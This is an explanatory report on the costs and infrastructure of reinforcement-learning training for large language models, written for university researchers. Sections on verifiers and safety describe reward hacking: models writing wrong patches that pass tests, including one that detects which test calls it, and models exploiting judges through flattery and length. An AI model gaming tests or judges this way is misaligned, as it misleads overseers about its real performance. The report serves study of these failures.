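Rollouts in a group also finish at different times, and the trainer can't calculate their advantages until it has all the scores. In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, with groups of eight and a limit of 128,000 tokens, between 3% and 8% of rollouts reached the limit. If these were spread at random, between 22% and 49% of groups would contain at least one. They probably cluster on hard problems, which would make the true share lower. One slow rollout, or straggler, took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours.

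*Laminar* (Sheng, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the University of Hong Kong and ByteDance, attributes severe underuse of GPUs to this extreme spread in length. As the short rollouts finish, the server has fewer left to generate in parallel, but it still has to fetch the model's weights for every token. By the end, a group of expensive chips may be working on a handful of very long answers.

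One response is to start more rollouts than the trainer needs and stop as soon as enough have finished. The trainer gets its data sooner, but the compute spent on the unfinished rollouts is wasted. The data will also tend to contain fewer long answers, because those are the most likely to be cut off. That could matter to a safety researcher studying how the model's reasoning changes during training.

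### Two measured runs

Chen and colleagues measured these losses in two runs on coding tasks, one with Qwen3-235B and one with GLM-5, a larger open-weight Chinese model. Both runs used 256 H200s and the same software, and both needed 512 rollouts per step, 16 for each of 32 problems. These are among the few public measurements of RL with models of this size. Several companies supplied chips, computing credits or technical help.

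| | Qwen3-235B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for training | 64 | 128 |
| Chips for generation | 192 | 128 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 |
| Time the trainer spent waiting | 30% | 74% |

Qwen3-235B generated long reasoning of widely varying length. To avoid waiting for the slowest rollouts, the system started extra ones and discarded 60% of all those it launched. At that rate, it has to launch about 1,280 rollouts to get 512. The discarded rollouts had either failed or not finished, so many of them used less compute than a complete one, but the total waste was still large. The problems were also slightly too hard for the model, and the number of groups without a correct answer rose sharply after the first training step.

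In the GLM-5 run, 55% of the problems were so easy that the model solved them on every attempt, and the system filtered out those groups of rollouts. The rollouts also grew longer, as the average number of tool calls rose from 20 to 51. The trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as the generator delivered useful ones, so it spent 74% of the time waiting. On 128 chips, that is equivalent to leaving about 95 idle.

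The two runs differ in too many ways to show what would have happened with another model or another split of the chips, but better-chosen problems would probably have helped GLM-5 a good deal. If the 55% of groups that the system filtered out had been useful, the supply of training data would have been about 2.2 times as large, and the trainer would have waited about 42% of the time instead of 74%. Harder problems might well have taken longer to attempt, which would have cancelled some of the gain. Problems also become easier for a model as it learns, so someone has to keep adjusting the mix.

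### What a thousand steps cost

The Qwen3-235B run delivered 1.95 usable rollouts per second, which is enough to estimate a budget:

512 rollouts / 1.95 per second ≈ 263 seconds per step

263 seconds × 256 chips / 3,600 ≈ 18.7 GPU-hours per step

A thousand steps would therefore take about 18,700 GPU-hours, or three days on the 256 chips. This would cost about $37,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour used earlier, or about $49,000 at $2.60, which allows for the rise in prices during 2026. Even the higher figure may be too low, because H200s usually rent for more than H100s.

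Each usable rollout in the Qwen3-235B run took 131 seconds of one chip's time, about 98 for generation and 33 for training, including the trainer's idle time. DeepSeek's average for R1-Zero was 69 seconds, with the same number of rollouts per step and a model almost three times as large. The two runs used different chips and software, so the comparison is inexact, but coding with tools probably explains part of the gap. At the Qwen3-235B rate, a run as long as R1-Zero's (10,400 steps) would take about 194,000 GPU-hours.

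Prime Intellect's *RL at 1T Scale* gives a second figure. The company, which makes the software Chen's team used for both runs, says it can train GLM-5 on software engineering tasks with 28 servers of H200s in less than five minutes per step. With eight chips in each server, that is at most 18.7 GPU-hours per step, about the same as in the Qwen3-235B run. But each step has only 256 rollouts, so each rollout takes up to twice as many GPU-hours. That seems efficient for a larger model and rollouts of up to 131,000 tokens. However, the figure comes from a developer promoting a newly optimised system, and a university group should probably not expect to match it at the first attempt.

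These estimates leave out failed runs, sandbox rental, the work of choosing problems, and monitoring. Lambert cites an OpenAI estimate that having one model check another's reasoning adds about 20% to the compute used to generate that reasoning. For the thousand-step run, that would add about 2,800 GPU-hours.

One server with eight H200s could supply 18,700 GPU-hours in 97 days, but it does not have enough memory for this run. Ordinary training needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the corrections to them and the running averages kept by the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights). For 235 billion parameters, that is about 3.8 terabytes, more than three times what the server's chips can hold. Others could move the optimiser's data to the server's ordinary memory, as Chen's team did, but the weights and corrections would still take up 940 of the chips' 1,128 gigabytes.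 That leaves 188 gigabytes, and the generator's own copy of the weights needs 235.

A server that can run Qwen3-235B with room for about a hundred long rollouts can't train it in the ordinary way. Chen and colleagues aimed for at least ten servers in each experiment, partly to fit models of this kind.

The estimate is more encouraging for a group that can rent a few hundred chips at once. One run of a thousand steps costs less than many research grants. Comparing two rewards with three runs each, as in the earlier example, would take 112,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $224,000, less than a fifth of the cost of six runs as large as R1-Zero's. But the behaviour of interest may not appear within a thousand steps, and that is difficult to know in advance.

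### Training while rollouts are still in progress

If the generator and trainer take turns, each is idle while the other runs. An asynchronous system runs both at once, and in many designs the trainer sends new weights to the generator partway through a rollout.

For Qwen3-235B, generating a batch took about 263 seconds, and training on it took about 186 seconds of actual work. If the same two sets of chips had taken turns, each step would have lasted 449 seconds, so running them together reduced the time by about 41%. For GLM-5, the trainer was busy only 26% of the time, and the same calculation gives a saving of about 21%. Asynchronous training can keep updates from adding time to each step, but it can't make up for slow generation. Developers can move chips from training to generation, as Microsoft AI has done, as long as they leave enough to hold the model and the data for an update.

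The drawback is that rollouts can be stale when they reach the trainer. The model may have changed several times since a rollout began, so the trainer is correcting mistakes that the current model might no longer make. The probability ratio in GRPO's update partly accounts for this. The ratio is close to 1 for fresh data, but as the data gets older, more of the ratios move far from 1, and clipping stops many of those tokens from contributing to the update.

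Standard GRPO doesn't clip the ratio when a rollout scored badly and the current model has become much more likely to write the same tokens. It keeps the large ratio so that the update can make those tokens less likely again. Microsoft AI found that these large ratios sometimes caused catastrophic jumps in update size, and added a hard limit of 50 on the ratio. That limit is very permissive, which suggests that some of the ratios had been extreme.

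Both teams also limited the age of the data. Chen and colleagues allowed a maximum staleness of 16 steps. Microsoft AI sent new weights to the generator after every five updates and discarded rollouts generated with weights more than eight versions (40 updates) old. A tighter limit wastes compute because the system must discard more slow rollouts or wait for them, but a looser limit risks unstable training. Neither team shows that its choice would suit another model.

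Staleness is worst for the hardest tasks. A 93-minute rollout, Microsoft's median for software engineering, would span 21 of the 263-second steps in the Qwen3-235B run, so a system with a 16-step staleness limit would reject it. Microsoft AI found that as it raised the length limit, longer rollouts, which usually came from the hardest problems, became staler because the many short ones kept the trainer moving ahead. Microsoft AI responded by making each update about 10% smaller.

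Even rollouts from the current weights can look slightly stale, because the generator and trainer run different software and calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Over a long rollout, these differences can add up and destabilise training. Microsoft AI reduced them by using 16-bit numbers in both the generator and the trainer. Chen and colleagues generated text with 8-bit weights in several of their runs, which saves memory. With 16-bit weights for Qwen3-235B, each group of eight H200s would have had room for about 107 full 32,000-token rollouts instead of 145.

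Microsoft AI mostly trains on older data in its large runs, but uses fresh data for smaller experiments and debugging. An outside group that uses fresh data in small runs to study large ones will get cleaner results, but it could miss any behaviour that appears only when the data is stale. The age of the data also depends on chip speed, so two groups can use the same settings and still train on different mixtures of old and new text.

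### Saving unfinished rollouts

A system can save a straggler and continue it in a later batch instead of discarding it. *APRIL* (2025) uses such partial rollouts to generate up to 44% more rollouts per unit of time, which reduces the time needed for a given number of rollouts by up to about 31%. *APRIL* also reports up to 8% higher final accuracy, so continuing old rollouts evidently doesn't have to harm the model.

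The saving is smaller if the server deletes a rollout's cache when the rollout stops, because the server must then reprocess the whole text before continuing. This is still much faster than generating the text, since the server can do it in parallel. When Chen and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-235B, using 32 chips for training and 64 for generation, the trainer still waited 60% of the time.

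Partial rollouts also create a new kind of staleness when the model works with files. Suppose the system pauses a rollout after the model has edited half of a program. When the rollout resumes, a newer version of the model has to continue from edits it might never have made, and the trainer then gives all the work the same advantage. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to their run's low success rate on the tasks, but they did not test this by turning off partial rollouts and keeping everything else the same. The difficulty does not arise for mathematics problems, where a rollout consists only of text.

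Sheng and colleagues argue that existing asynchronous systems are too rigid because they update the weights for all rollouts at the same time. Rollouts vary so much in length that no single update time suits them all. Updating each part of the generator when it is ready avoids this problem, but the trainer then receives rollouts from more versions of the model at once.

### Using cheaper chips for generation

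Cloud companies rent out spare chips at a discount but can take them back at short notice. These chips are a poor choice for training, where all the chips have to exchange data constantly and losing one can stop the rest. They are much better suited to generation, because each copy of the model can write its rollouts independently. Large systems have to handle failures anyway. When a generating server fails mid-request, Microsoft AI's software sends the request to another server, so the run slows down but does not lose the rollout.

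In the Qwen3-235B run, three quarters of the chips were generating text. Replacing those with interruptible chips at half the price would cut the cost of a thousand steps from about $37,000 to $23,000, before counting lost work. Some loss is unavoidable because an interruption wipes out the cache, and a replacement server has to load 235 gigabytes of weights before it can generate text. A rollout that moves between servers may also resume under newer weights. Frequent interruptions could easily cancel much of the discount on tasks that last an hour or more, so interruptible chips are better suited to short mathematics problems.

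A university may not need to rent chips for generating rollouts. A shared cluster has idle chips at night and between other people's jobs, and a system that can tolerate interruptions could use them for generation. Each server would still need enough memory for a complete copy of the model, and the trainer would still need a reliable group of well-connected chips.

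## What does it take to run verifiers and environments?

The estimates so far cover generating rollouts and training on them. Every rollout also has to be scored, and many tasks require a sandboxed computer for the model to use. The hardware for this often costs far less than the GPUs. Writing good tasks and keeping thousands of sandboxes working are harder, and they take skilled staff as well as money.

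### Checking exact answers

Answer checkers for mathematics require the least compute of any verifier, and they run on ordinary processors (CPUs). In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) ran 307,420 such checks on five CPU machines, about as many as 600 training steps with 512 rollouts each would need.

These programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on mathematics problems. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on one of the harder datasets. They rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models.

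Many of the causes are trivial. Xin rewrote known answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a full stop, and four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of the same software library gave different verdicts about half the time. Models don't add stray full stops as often as Xin did, so these are not the error rates in a real run. But the settings could still matter, and a recipe that only names its checker omits them.

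Wrongly rejecting a correct answer changes what the model learns. In the earlier example, two of eight rollouts were correct and each had an advantage of +1.73. If the checker rejects one of them for its punctuation, that rollout's advantage falls to −0.38 and the other's rises to +2.65, so the update favours the accepted way of writing the answer. In deliberately simple experiments, *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that systematic errors could slow learning, halt it early or make it collapse, and that the overall error rate did not reliably predict which would happen.

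Wrong acceptances are rarer. One of Xin's checkers treated numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal, so it accepted every answer that was off by one if the true value was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer if the true value was smaller.

A small language model can recheck the answers that the program rejects. When Huang and colleagues added one, training took 25.7% longer and the trained model's average score rose from 55.0 to 57.3. They then tried checkers fine-tuned for this task. Some were more accurate on a fixed set of answers but worse in training, because the model being trained began to produce text that they wrongly accepted. In separate tests, even empty or garbled answers could pass.

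### Running tests in sandboxes

A test suite can't run without the project's other files and the right libraries and language version. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that gives each coding rollout a sandbox with all of these installed. After the model finishes, the trainer copies the model's changes into a second, clean sandbox and runs the tests there. Amazon created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks, or about 26,000 per run.

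Each sandbox typically reserved two virtual processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. At that size, 512 simultaneous rollouts would fill about 25 of the smaller-memory servers in Amazon's cluster. This is a lot of equipment for a university group, but CPU servers are cheap compared with GPUs. Yan and colleagues estimate that sandboxes added between 1.7% and 4.0% to GPU costs. If the same ratio held for the thousand-step Qwen3-235B run, sandboxes would add between $630 and $1,480 to the $37,000 bill.

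Faster sandboxes would save little on long tasks. In *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026) found that some types of sandbox took up to 110 times as long to start as others. Over 150 actions, though, the slowest type took only 19 seconds longer than the fastest. That is about 0.3% of a 93-minute software engineering rollout. The researchers, who work for the sandbox vendor Daytona, point out that the difference adds up to 5,316 hours of sandbox time over a million rollouts.

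Smaller groups can also simplify the set-up. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) ran RL on 1,600 coding tasks without containers, the usual way of packaging a project with the software it needs, and used at most 32 CPU cores.

### When sandboxes fail

Chen and colleagues rented sandboxes from the cloud company Modal for a coding run with Qwen3-235B and varied the number of simultaneous rollouts from 96 to 960. At 960, some sandboxes failed to start and others took an hour to start. The team returned to 96, which made generation inefficient, and used 256 and then 360 in later stages.

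The team suspected it was misusing Modal's software but could not find the cause during the run. Afterwards, the team and Modal traced the problem to a resource limit on the team's account. Modal raised the limit, and the team confirmed that large numbers of sandboxes then ran reliably.

The fix was a change to an account setting, so more GPUs would not have helped. Finding it required people who understood the whole system and a supplier willing to investigate. Chen's team had free credits from Modal and help from developers of the software that generated the rollouts. A doctoral student with an ordinary account might have taken much longer, or settled for 96 rollouts and a slower experiment.

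Even inside Amazon, Yan's team ran into service limits. It began with a hosted Amazon service that by default allowed 1,000 simultaneous sessions and 30 calls a second. It obtained higher call limits, but requests to stop sessions reached about 117 a second and rollouts timed out. The team then built its own service, and its paper documents 41 operational problems. In one group of 39 runs, only 69.5% of recorded attempts to start a rollout obtained a sandbox, and most of the failures were due to incidents in 12 of the runs.

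Harder tasks bring further problems. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers needed sandbox capacity from several providers and locations. Their first method of isolating the sandboxes also caused subtle bugs when tasks required several containers to work together.

A fault that changes the score unnoticed is worse for a researcher than one that stops the run. When Yan's team tested 500 reference solutions, the results for 15 varied with the conditions, and 11 of those changed when the sandbox had no internet access. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports environment failures that made the reward independent of what the model did. If such failures mostly affect long rollouts, training could make the model avoid long work, and a researcher might mistake this for a change in its motives.

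All of this takes engineering time. Chen's team lost many runs to failures in another provider's sandboxes. Sometimes abandoned sandboxes had used up the quota or the account had run out of credit, and the errors usually appeared late in the run. The team also spent a long time reinstalling one software library, and worked out parts of an RL program by trial and error because the documentation was sparse.

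Johannes Hagemann of Prime Intellect says on Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* that even some large companies may have nobody who can debug a GPU cluster. His company sells a solution, but Chen's experience suggests that he is right about the difficulty. Coding agents may now take over some of this work, though someone still has to notice when a sandbox fault has corrupted the results. *Reinforcement learning is an infrastructure problem* (Liu, Frye and Walters, 2026) presents a free Modal library that lets a user ask an agent to set up a run.

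### Tests that accept wrong solutions

A sandbox can work correctly and still run inadequate tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked language models to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8%. One patch checked which function was calling it and skipped the fix only when called from two of the tests.

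The attacking models saw the tests and part of the correct solution, which a model in training normally would not see. But wrong patches also pass the tests in ordinary attempts. Rajan examined 873 attempts that had passed the tests, taken from the training data of an open coding model, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong.

Repairing tests is slow. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks, or about 50 minutes for each task they repaired or removed. Rajan still found wrong patches that the tests accepted for 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version.

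Weak tests don't always do much harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared training on simple programming tasks with about three tests per task and with about a hundred. After 400 steps, the model trained with more tests solved only 0.20 percentage points more new problems, well within the uncertainty. But short, simple functions probably leave little room for cheating. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) found larger benefits from stronger tests on 4,889 realistic software engineering tasks.

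### Language models as judges

A language model that judges essays or medical advice usually follows a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The model has to run throughout training, on its own GPUs or through a paid service, and may need a separate request for each criterion. Runs in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) made about 7,000 to 7,700 requests per training step, or at least 700,000 over 100 steps.

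In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a method that used a judge took 11.7 hours on five GPUs, compared with 8.8 hours on four for standard GRPO. It therefore took 33% more time and 66% more GPU-hours. Smaller judges can reduce the compute needed. *DecomposeRL* (2026) replaced a 32-billion-parameter judge with eight small specialised ones, which reduced a run from 240 GPU-hours to 48 and lowered accuracy by half a point on the main tests. Training the small judges took another 24 GPU-hours, but they can be reused.

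Judges fail in more varied ways than test suites because they respond to how an answer sounds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists length, flattery and self-praise among the features that models have exploited. A rising score may therefore mean that answers are better or just more flattering, and often there is no exact answer to check them against.

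### Long tasks with tools

Verification is most expensive for tasks where the model searches, reads and writes a report for a judge to score. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a model with only 8 billion parameters to do this. The model could make up to ten tool calls per rollout to search the web, read pages and look up scientific papers. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics and scored the reports. The final run took about 70 days on 16 H100s. That is 27,000 GPU-hours, which would cost about $54,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

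Slow outside services can also leave GPUs idle. *RubricEM* (2026) started with 32 H100s and dropped to 16 after a week because the paid services could not respond quickly enough to keep them all busy. The run took 20 days and 10,368 GPU-hours.

Better verification can reduce these costs. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) spent about $1,700 in total and matched DR Tulu's average on three benchmarks after 140 steps, compared with 1,900 for DR Tulu. The paper attributes this to more detailed rubrics that link each criterion to evidence. DR Tulu also worked with a free judge. Its average result after 1,000 steps was only 1.3 points lower when the 8-billion-parameter starting model wrote the rubrics and scored the reports.

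### What a task costs to make

For an Epoch AI report, Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI companies. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each, with rare cases at $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a good replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and quality control as the main obstacle to making more tasks.

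Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that companies should pay even more. They are at Mechanize, which sells environments and so benefits if buyers agree. Their reasoning is that tasks and compute complement each other, so training an expensive model on poor tasks wastes most of the compute. They calculate the compute spent on one task like this:

compute per task = tokens per rollout × price per token × rollouts × uses

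Mechanize forecasts rollouts of 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens and 64 rollouts per task, each use of a task would cost $480. Five uses across different runs would bring the total to $2,400, so spending only $100 on the task itself looks like a false economy. Barber and Denain repeat the $2,400 figure from Mechanize, so theirs is not an independent estimate.

Some of the assumptions are generous. Erdil and colleagues say that DeepSeek-R1's training used 64 rollouts per task, but DeepSeek reported 16 for R1-Zero. They also price tokens at the rate xAI charged customers for Grok 4. That is reasonable for a company that could sell the same computing time, but a university pays only for the chips. At $2 per GPU-hour, each usable rollout in the Qwen3-235B run cost about seven cents.

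| Case | Cost per rollout | Rollouts per use | Uses | Compute per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize's figures for mid-2025 | $1.50 | 64 | 5 | $480 |
| Mechanize's forecast for 2026 | $7.50 | 64 | 5 | $2,400 |
| The same forecast with 16 rollouts | $7.50 | 16 | 5 | $600 |
| Qwen3-235B, 1,000 tasks for 1,000 steps | $0.07 | 16 | 32 | $37 |

The last row assumes that a university uses the same 1,000 tasks throughout the run, with 32 in each step. At $200 each, the tasks would cost $200,000, more than five times the $37,000 spent on compute. At $2,000 each, they would cost $2 million. Mechanize's argument may well hold for a frontier company, but by the same reasoning, most outsiders spend too little on compute per task to justify buying expensive tasks. They will usually rely on free ones, even if a grant pays for their GPU-hours but not for tasks.

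### What outsiders can get for free

Good RL software is free. Chen and colleagues trace much of it to OpenRLHF, an early effort to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's methods, whose developers later built the popular programs verl and slime. They credit these tools with making RL research feasible in academia. Liu and colleagues say that almost all the successful teams they see start from open software of this kind.

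Free computing is scarcer. Modal offers $30 of it a month, which would buy 15 GPU-hours at $2 each. That is enough to debug a small experiment but not enough for one step of the Qwen3-235B run. Larger gifts, such as Chen's credits, usually depend on an arrangement with the company.

Open coding tasks are numerous. Kourabi and Patel (2026) explain in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that the SWE-rebench project started with 450,000 code changes from public repositories. It kept the 21,336 that made at least one failing test pass and met other conditions. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the same kind of source for V3.2. Another project, SWE-smith, can create more tasks by adding bugs to working programs.

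The gap between academia and industry is wider in the variety of environments. Prime Intellect runs an open Environments Hub where anyone can share tasks, but Kourabi and Patel say that most of the more than 35 start-ups selling environments keep theirs closed and sell them under exclusive contracts. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which would cost at least $4 million at $20,000 each. Companies also pay doctors, lawyers and finance workers to design tasks and write the scoring criteria. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, benchmarks for tasks of this kind typically contain a few dozen to a few hundred examples, far too few for training.

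Companies can also keep adjusting the difficulty of their tasks. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed on at least 2% to 3% of attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the model succeeds on about 70%. An open collection doesn't change as models improve, and even a donated set of frontier tasks might be too hard for the small models that most outside groups can afford to train.

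### Why the choice of verifier matters for safety

Reward hacking requires a flaw in the scoring. A strict answer checker almost never passes a wrong answer, so a model trained only on clean mathematics problems has little to exploit. If a researcher finds no hacking there, the model may have had no tendency to cheat or no opportunity. A model can write special cases for the tests if the test suite is weak, or bluff if the judge gives confident answers higher scores.

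The model also has to stumble on a flaw before it can learn to exploit it, because RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in some rollout. Wang and colleagues added known biases to a judge in eight experiments, and a small model learned to exploit them in six. In the other two, the rewarded behaviour was probably too rare for the model to discover during the run. A stronger model might have tried it sooner.

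Studying reward hacking by planting flaws takes little compute. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) used about 242 GPU-hours in total. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), half of the training tasks were open to gaming, and runs took 15 to 40 minutes on average. The drawback is that the researchers choose the flaw, and according to the second paper's full title, even the direction of the result can depend on the environment's design.

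The flaws in companies' private environments are harder to study. Companies have strong reasons to fix the obvious ones, so those that remain may be subtler than any in the open collections. A university could match a company's model size and number of steps and still miss a hack that depends on a bug in a private copy of Slack. Access to a sample of the private environments might help more than additional GPU-hours. Checking them need not be expensive, since Rajan's tests on the 49 SWE-bench tasks cost $14.36 in model calls.

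## Why is a published recipe not enough to predict what happens at scale?

A group without the compute for a long run could try a published recipe for a few hundred steps on a small model. This is useful for finding bugs but unreliable for choosing between two recipes, because the one that leads early on may end up well behind. The most thorough public evidence comes from Khatri and colleagues, who used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare ways of running RL. The team included researchers from several universities, many of whom did the work at Meta. Their GB200 chips have roughly two and a half times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100, so the total is closer to a million H100-hours.

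### A curve for comparing recipes

Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The team set aside 1,000 problems from the same collection and measured the model's pass rate on them every 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. It then fitted a curve to each run:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, in GPU-hours. R(C) is the pass rate at that point, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the run would approach if it continued indefinitely. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, so a small Cmid means fast early progress. B controls the steepness of the curve. At twice Cmid, a run with B = 1 has made 67% of its gain, and a run with B = 2 has made 80%.

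Two recipes can therefore differ in their ceiling (A) or in how quickly they approach it (B and Cmid). A short run mostly shows the speed. For example, suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at a pass rate of 0.30 and have B = 2. The fast recipe has a ceiling of 0.50 and a Cmid of 1,000 GPU-hours, and the slow one has a ceiling of 0.65 and a Cmid of 4,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Fast recipe | Slow recipe |
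|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.321 |
| 2,000 | 0.460 | 0.370 |
| 4,000 | 0.488 | 0.475 |
| 8,000 | 0.497 | 0.580 |
| 16,000 | 0.499 | 0.629 |
| 100,000 | 0.500 | 0.649 |

At 2,000 GPU-hours, for example, the slow recipe scores 0.30 + 0.35 / (1 + 2²) = 0.37. A group that stopped there would see the fast recipe nine points ahead and pick it. The curves cross at about 4,400 GPU-hours, and by 16,000 the fast recipe is 13 points behind. Longer training would not close the gap because the fast recipe has a lower ceiling, a limitation Khatri and colleagues point out in the slides for a 2026 conference talk.

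### Settings that look worse at first

Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches and longer rollouts both slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. The values below come from their fitted curves.

| Setting | Ceiling (A) | Cmid, in GPU-hours | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: 768 rollouts per step, up to 14,000 tokens | 0.610 | 2,542 | 1.92 |
| 2,048 rollouts per step | 0.645 | 10,909 | 1.70 |
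| Up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 | 1.89 |

According to these values, the standard run has made 70% of its eventual gain after 4,000 GPU-hours. The run with larger batches has made 15% of its own, and the run with longer rollouts, which each take more chip time, has made 12%. Where the curves cross depends on the starting pass rate. If that rate was between 0.2 and 0.4, the run with larger batches would overtake the standard one between 30,000 and 45,000 GPU-hours. Few university groups could run either version for that long, so most would reasonably conclude that smaller batches are better, which is true for their budgets.

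Which model size performs best can also depend on the compute budget. Wolfe's *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs* describes experiments by Tan and colleagues on more than 60 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. At lower budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute, but the larger model did better at higher budgets.

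### Small details that change the ceiling

Some of the mismatch between the generator's probabilities and the trainer's comes from the network's last layer. When Khatri and colleagues switched this layer to 32-bit numbers in both the generator and the trainer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. This improvement was bigger than the one they got from larger batches, but a published recipe could easily omit the setting.

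They later combined their best choices into one recipe, called ScaleRL, and tested each choice by removing it. The 8-billion-parameter model did about as well without the 32-bit layer as with it, but Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, clearly did better with it. Someone who tested the complete recipe only on the small model would probably have dropped the fix.

Published settings don't always transfer. DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, clips the probability ratio less tightly for increases than for decreases. Khatri and colleagues found that DAPO's upper limit affected the performance ceiling, which rose as they loosened the limit and then fell. For another method, GSPO, the clipping range in the original paper did not work well on their model, and they needed one about ten times as wide. They had enough compute to try several values, but a group with enough for only one run might have blamed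 the method for the poor result.

Even the same data can have opposite effects on different models. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training also reversed RL's effect on the share of a set of programming problems that the model could solve at least once in 1,024 attempts.

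### Problems that appear late

A recipe can also work for days and then fail. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and individual improvements delayed the instability to between 5,000 and 7,000. So they stopped most early comparisons at 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours and trained a version for longer only if it had proved stable.

The ScaleRL team traced many of the failures to rollouts that reached the length limit. When the limit cut off 10% to 15% of rollouts, performance usually fell and did not recover without intervention. Under ScaleRL, the share of rollouts cut off stayed below 5% for most of training on the small model and below 1% on the larger Scout. Larger models seem to be better at finishing within the limit, so a small-scale copy of a recipe may fail in a way the original did not. The team's version of DeepSeek's recipe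 became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, although DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, using a model over 80 times as large and a much higher length limit.

Size doesn't always help, however. Some runs with GSPO suddenly got much worse partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model, but repeated restarts failed to rescue Scout. The team looked for a bug but found none.

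These thresholds come from one model and one set of problems, so they don't establish 4,000 GPU-hours as a general danger point. Still, they show that a short run can't rule out problems later in training. The early comparisons took about two days on the team's 80 chips and would have taken three weeks on eight.

### How much does forecasting help outsiders?

Khatri and colleagues argue that academics have been sidelined because there is no reliable way to identify promising methods in advance. Their curve is meant to provide one. If it works, a university could run the first part of an experiment and use the curve to predict the rest instead of running it. In the largest of the tests the method passed, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly forecast its pass rate at 100,000.

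The saving is smaller than it sounds, because the first half of a very expensive run is still expensive. The next table shows the forecasts the team checked. The cost column uses an assumed rate of $5 per GPU-hour, the earlier $2 rate scaled up for the GB200's speed.

| Run | GPU-hours used for the fit | Forecast checked up to | Time for the fit on 80 chips | Cost of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
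| 8-billion-parameter model, tests of ScaleRL | 8,000 | 16,000 | 4 days | $40,000 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 45,000 | 8 days | $80,000 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, longest run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 26 days | $250,000 |

These forecasts extend two to three times as far as the data they are based on. Comparing two recipes with the cheapest fit would cost about $80,000 instead of $160,000. That makes some projects affordable, but mostly for groups that could already have paid for nearly the full run. On a single machine with eight GB200s, each fit would take six weeks.

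Very short runs can't be used to fit the curve, because the pass rate rises quickly during roughly the first 1,000 steps before settling onto it. The team therefore usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit. The excluded portion has about as many steps as the whole Qwen3-235B run costed earlier.

There is also a mathematical reason why early data says little about the ceiling. When C is much smaller than Cmid, the curve is close to

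R(C) ≈ R0 + (A − R0) × (C / Cmid)^B

A high ceiling with a late midpoint then looks almost the same as a low ceiling with an early one. Suppose the slow recipe in the invented example had a ceiling of 0.50 instead of 0.65, and a Cmid of 3,024 GPU-hours instead of 4,000. The two versions would differ by about 0.001 at 1,000 GPU-hours, 0.009 at 2,000 and 0.136 at 16,000. No fitting method could reliably distinguish them using noisy measurements from only the first 1,000 hours. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave up on estimating ceilings for this reason in their chess study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, and fitted a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

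The forecast also depends on the choice of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, the predicted ceiling was 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve everything. Leaving out more of the early data lowered it to 0.74. Their own curve gave 0.645 either way, and the run levelled off near 0.65. This is good evidence for their curve, but they had a 100,000-hour run to check it against.

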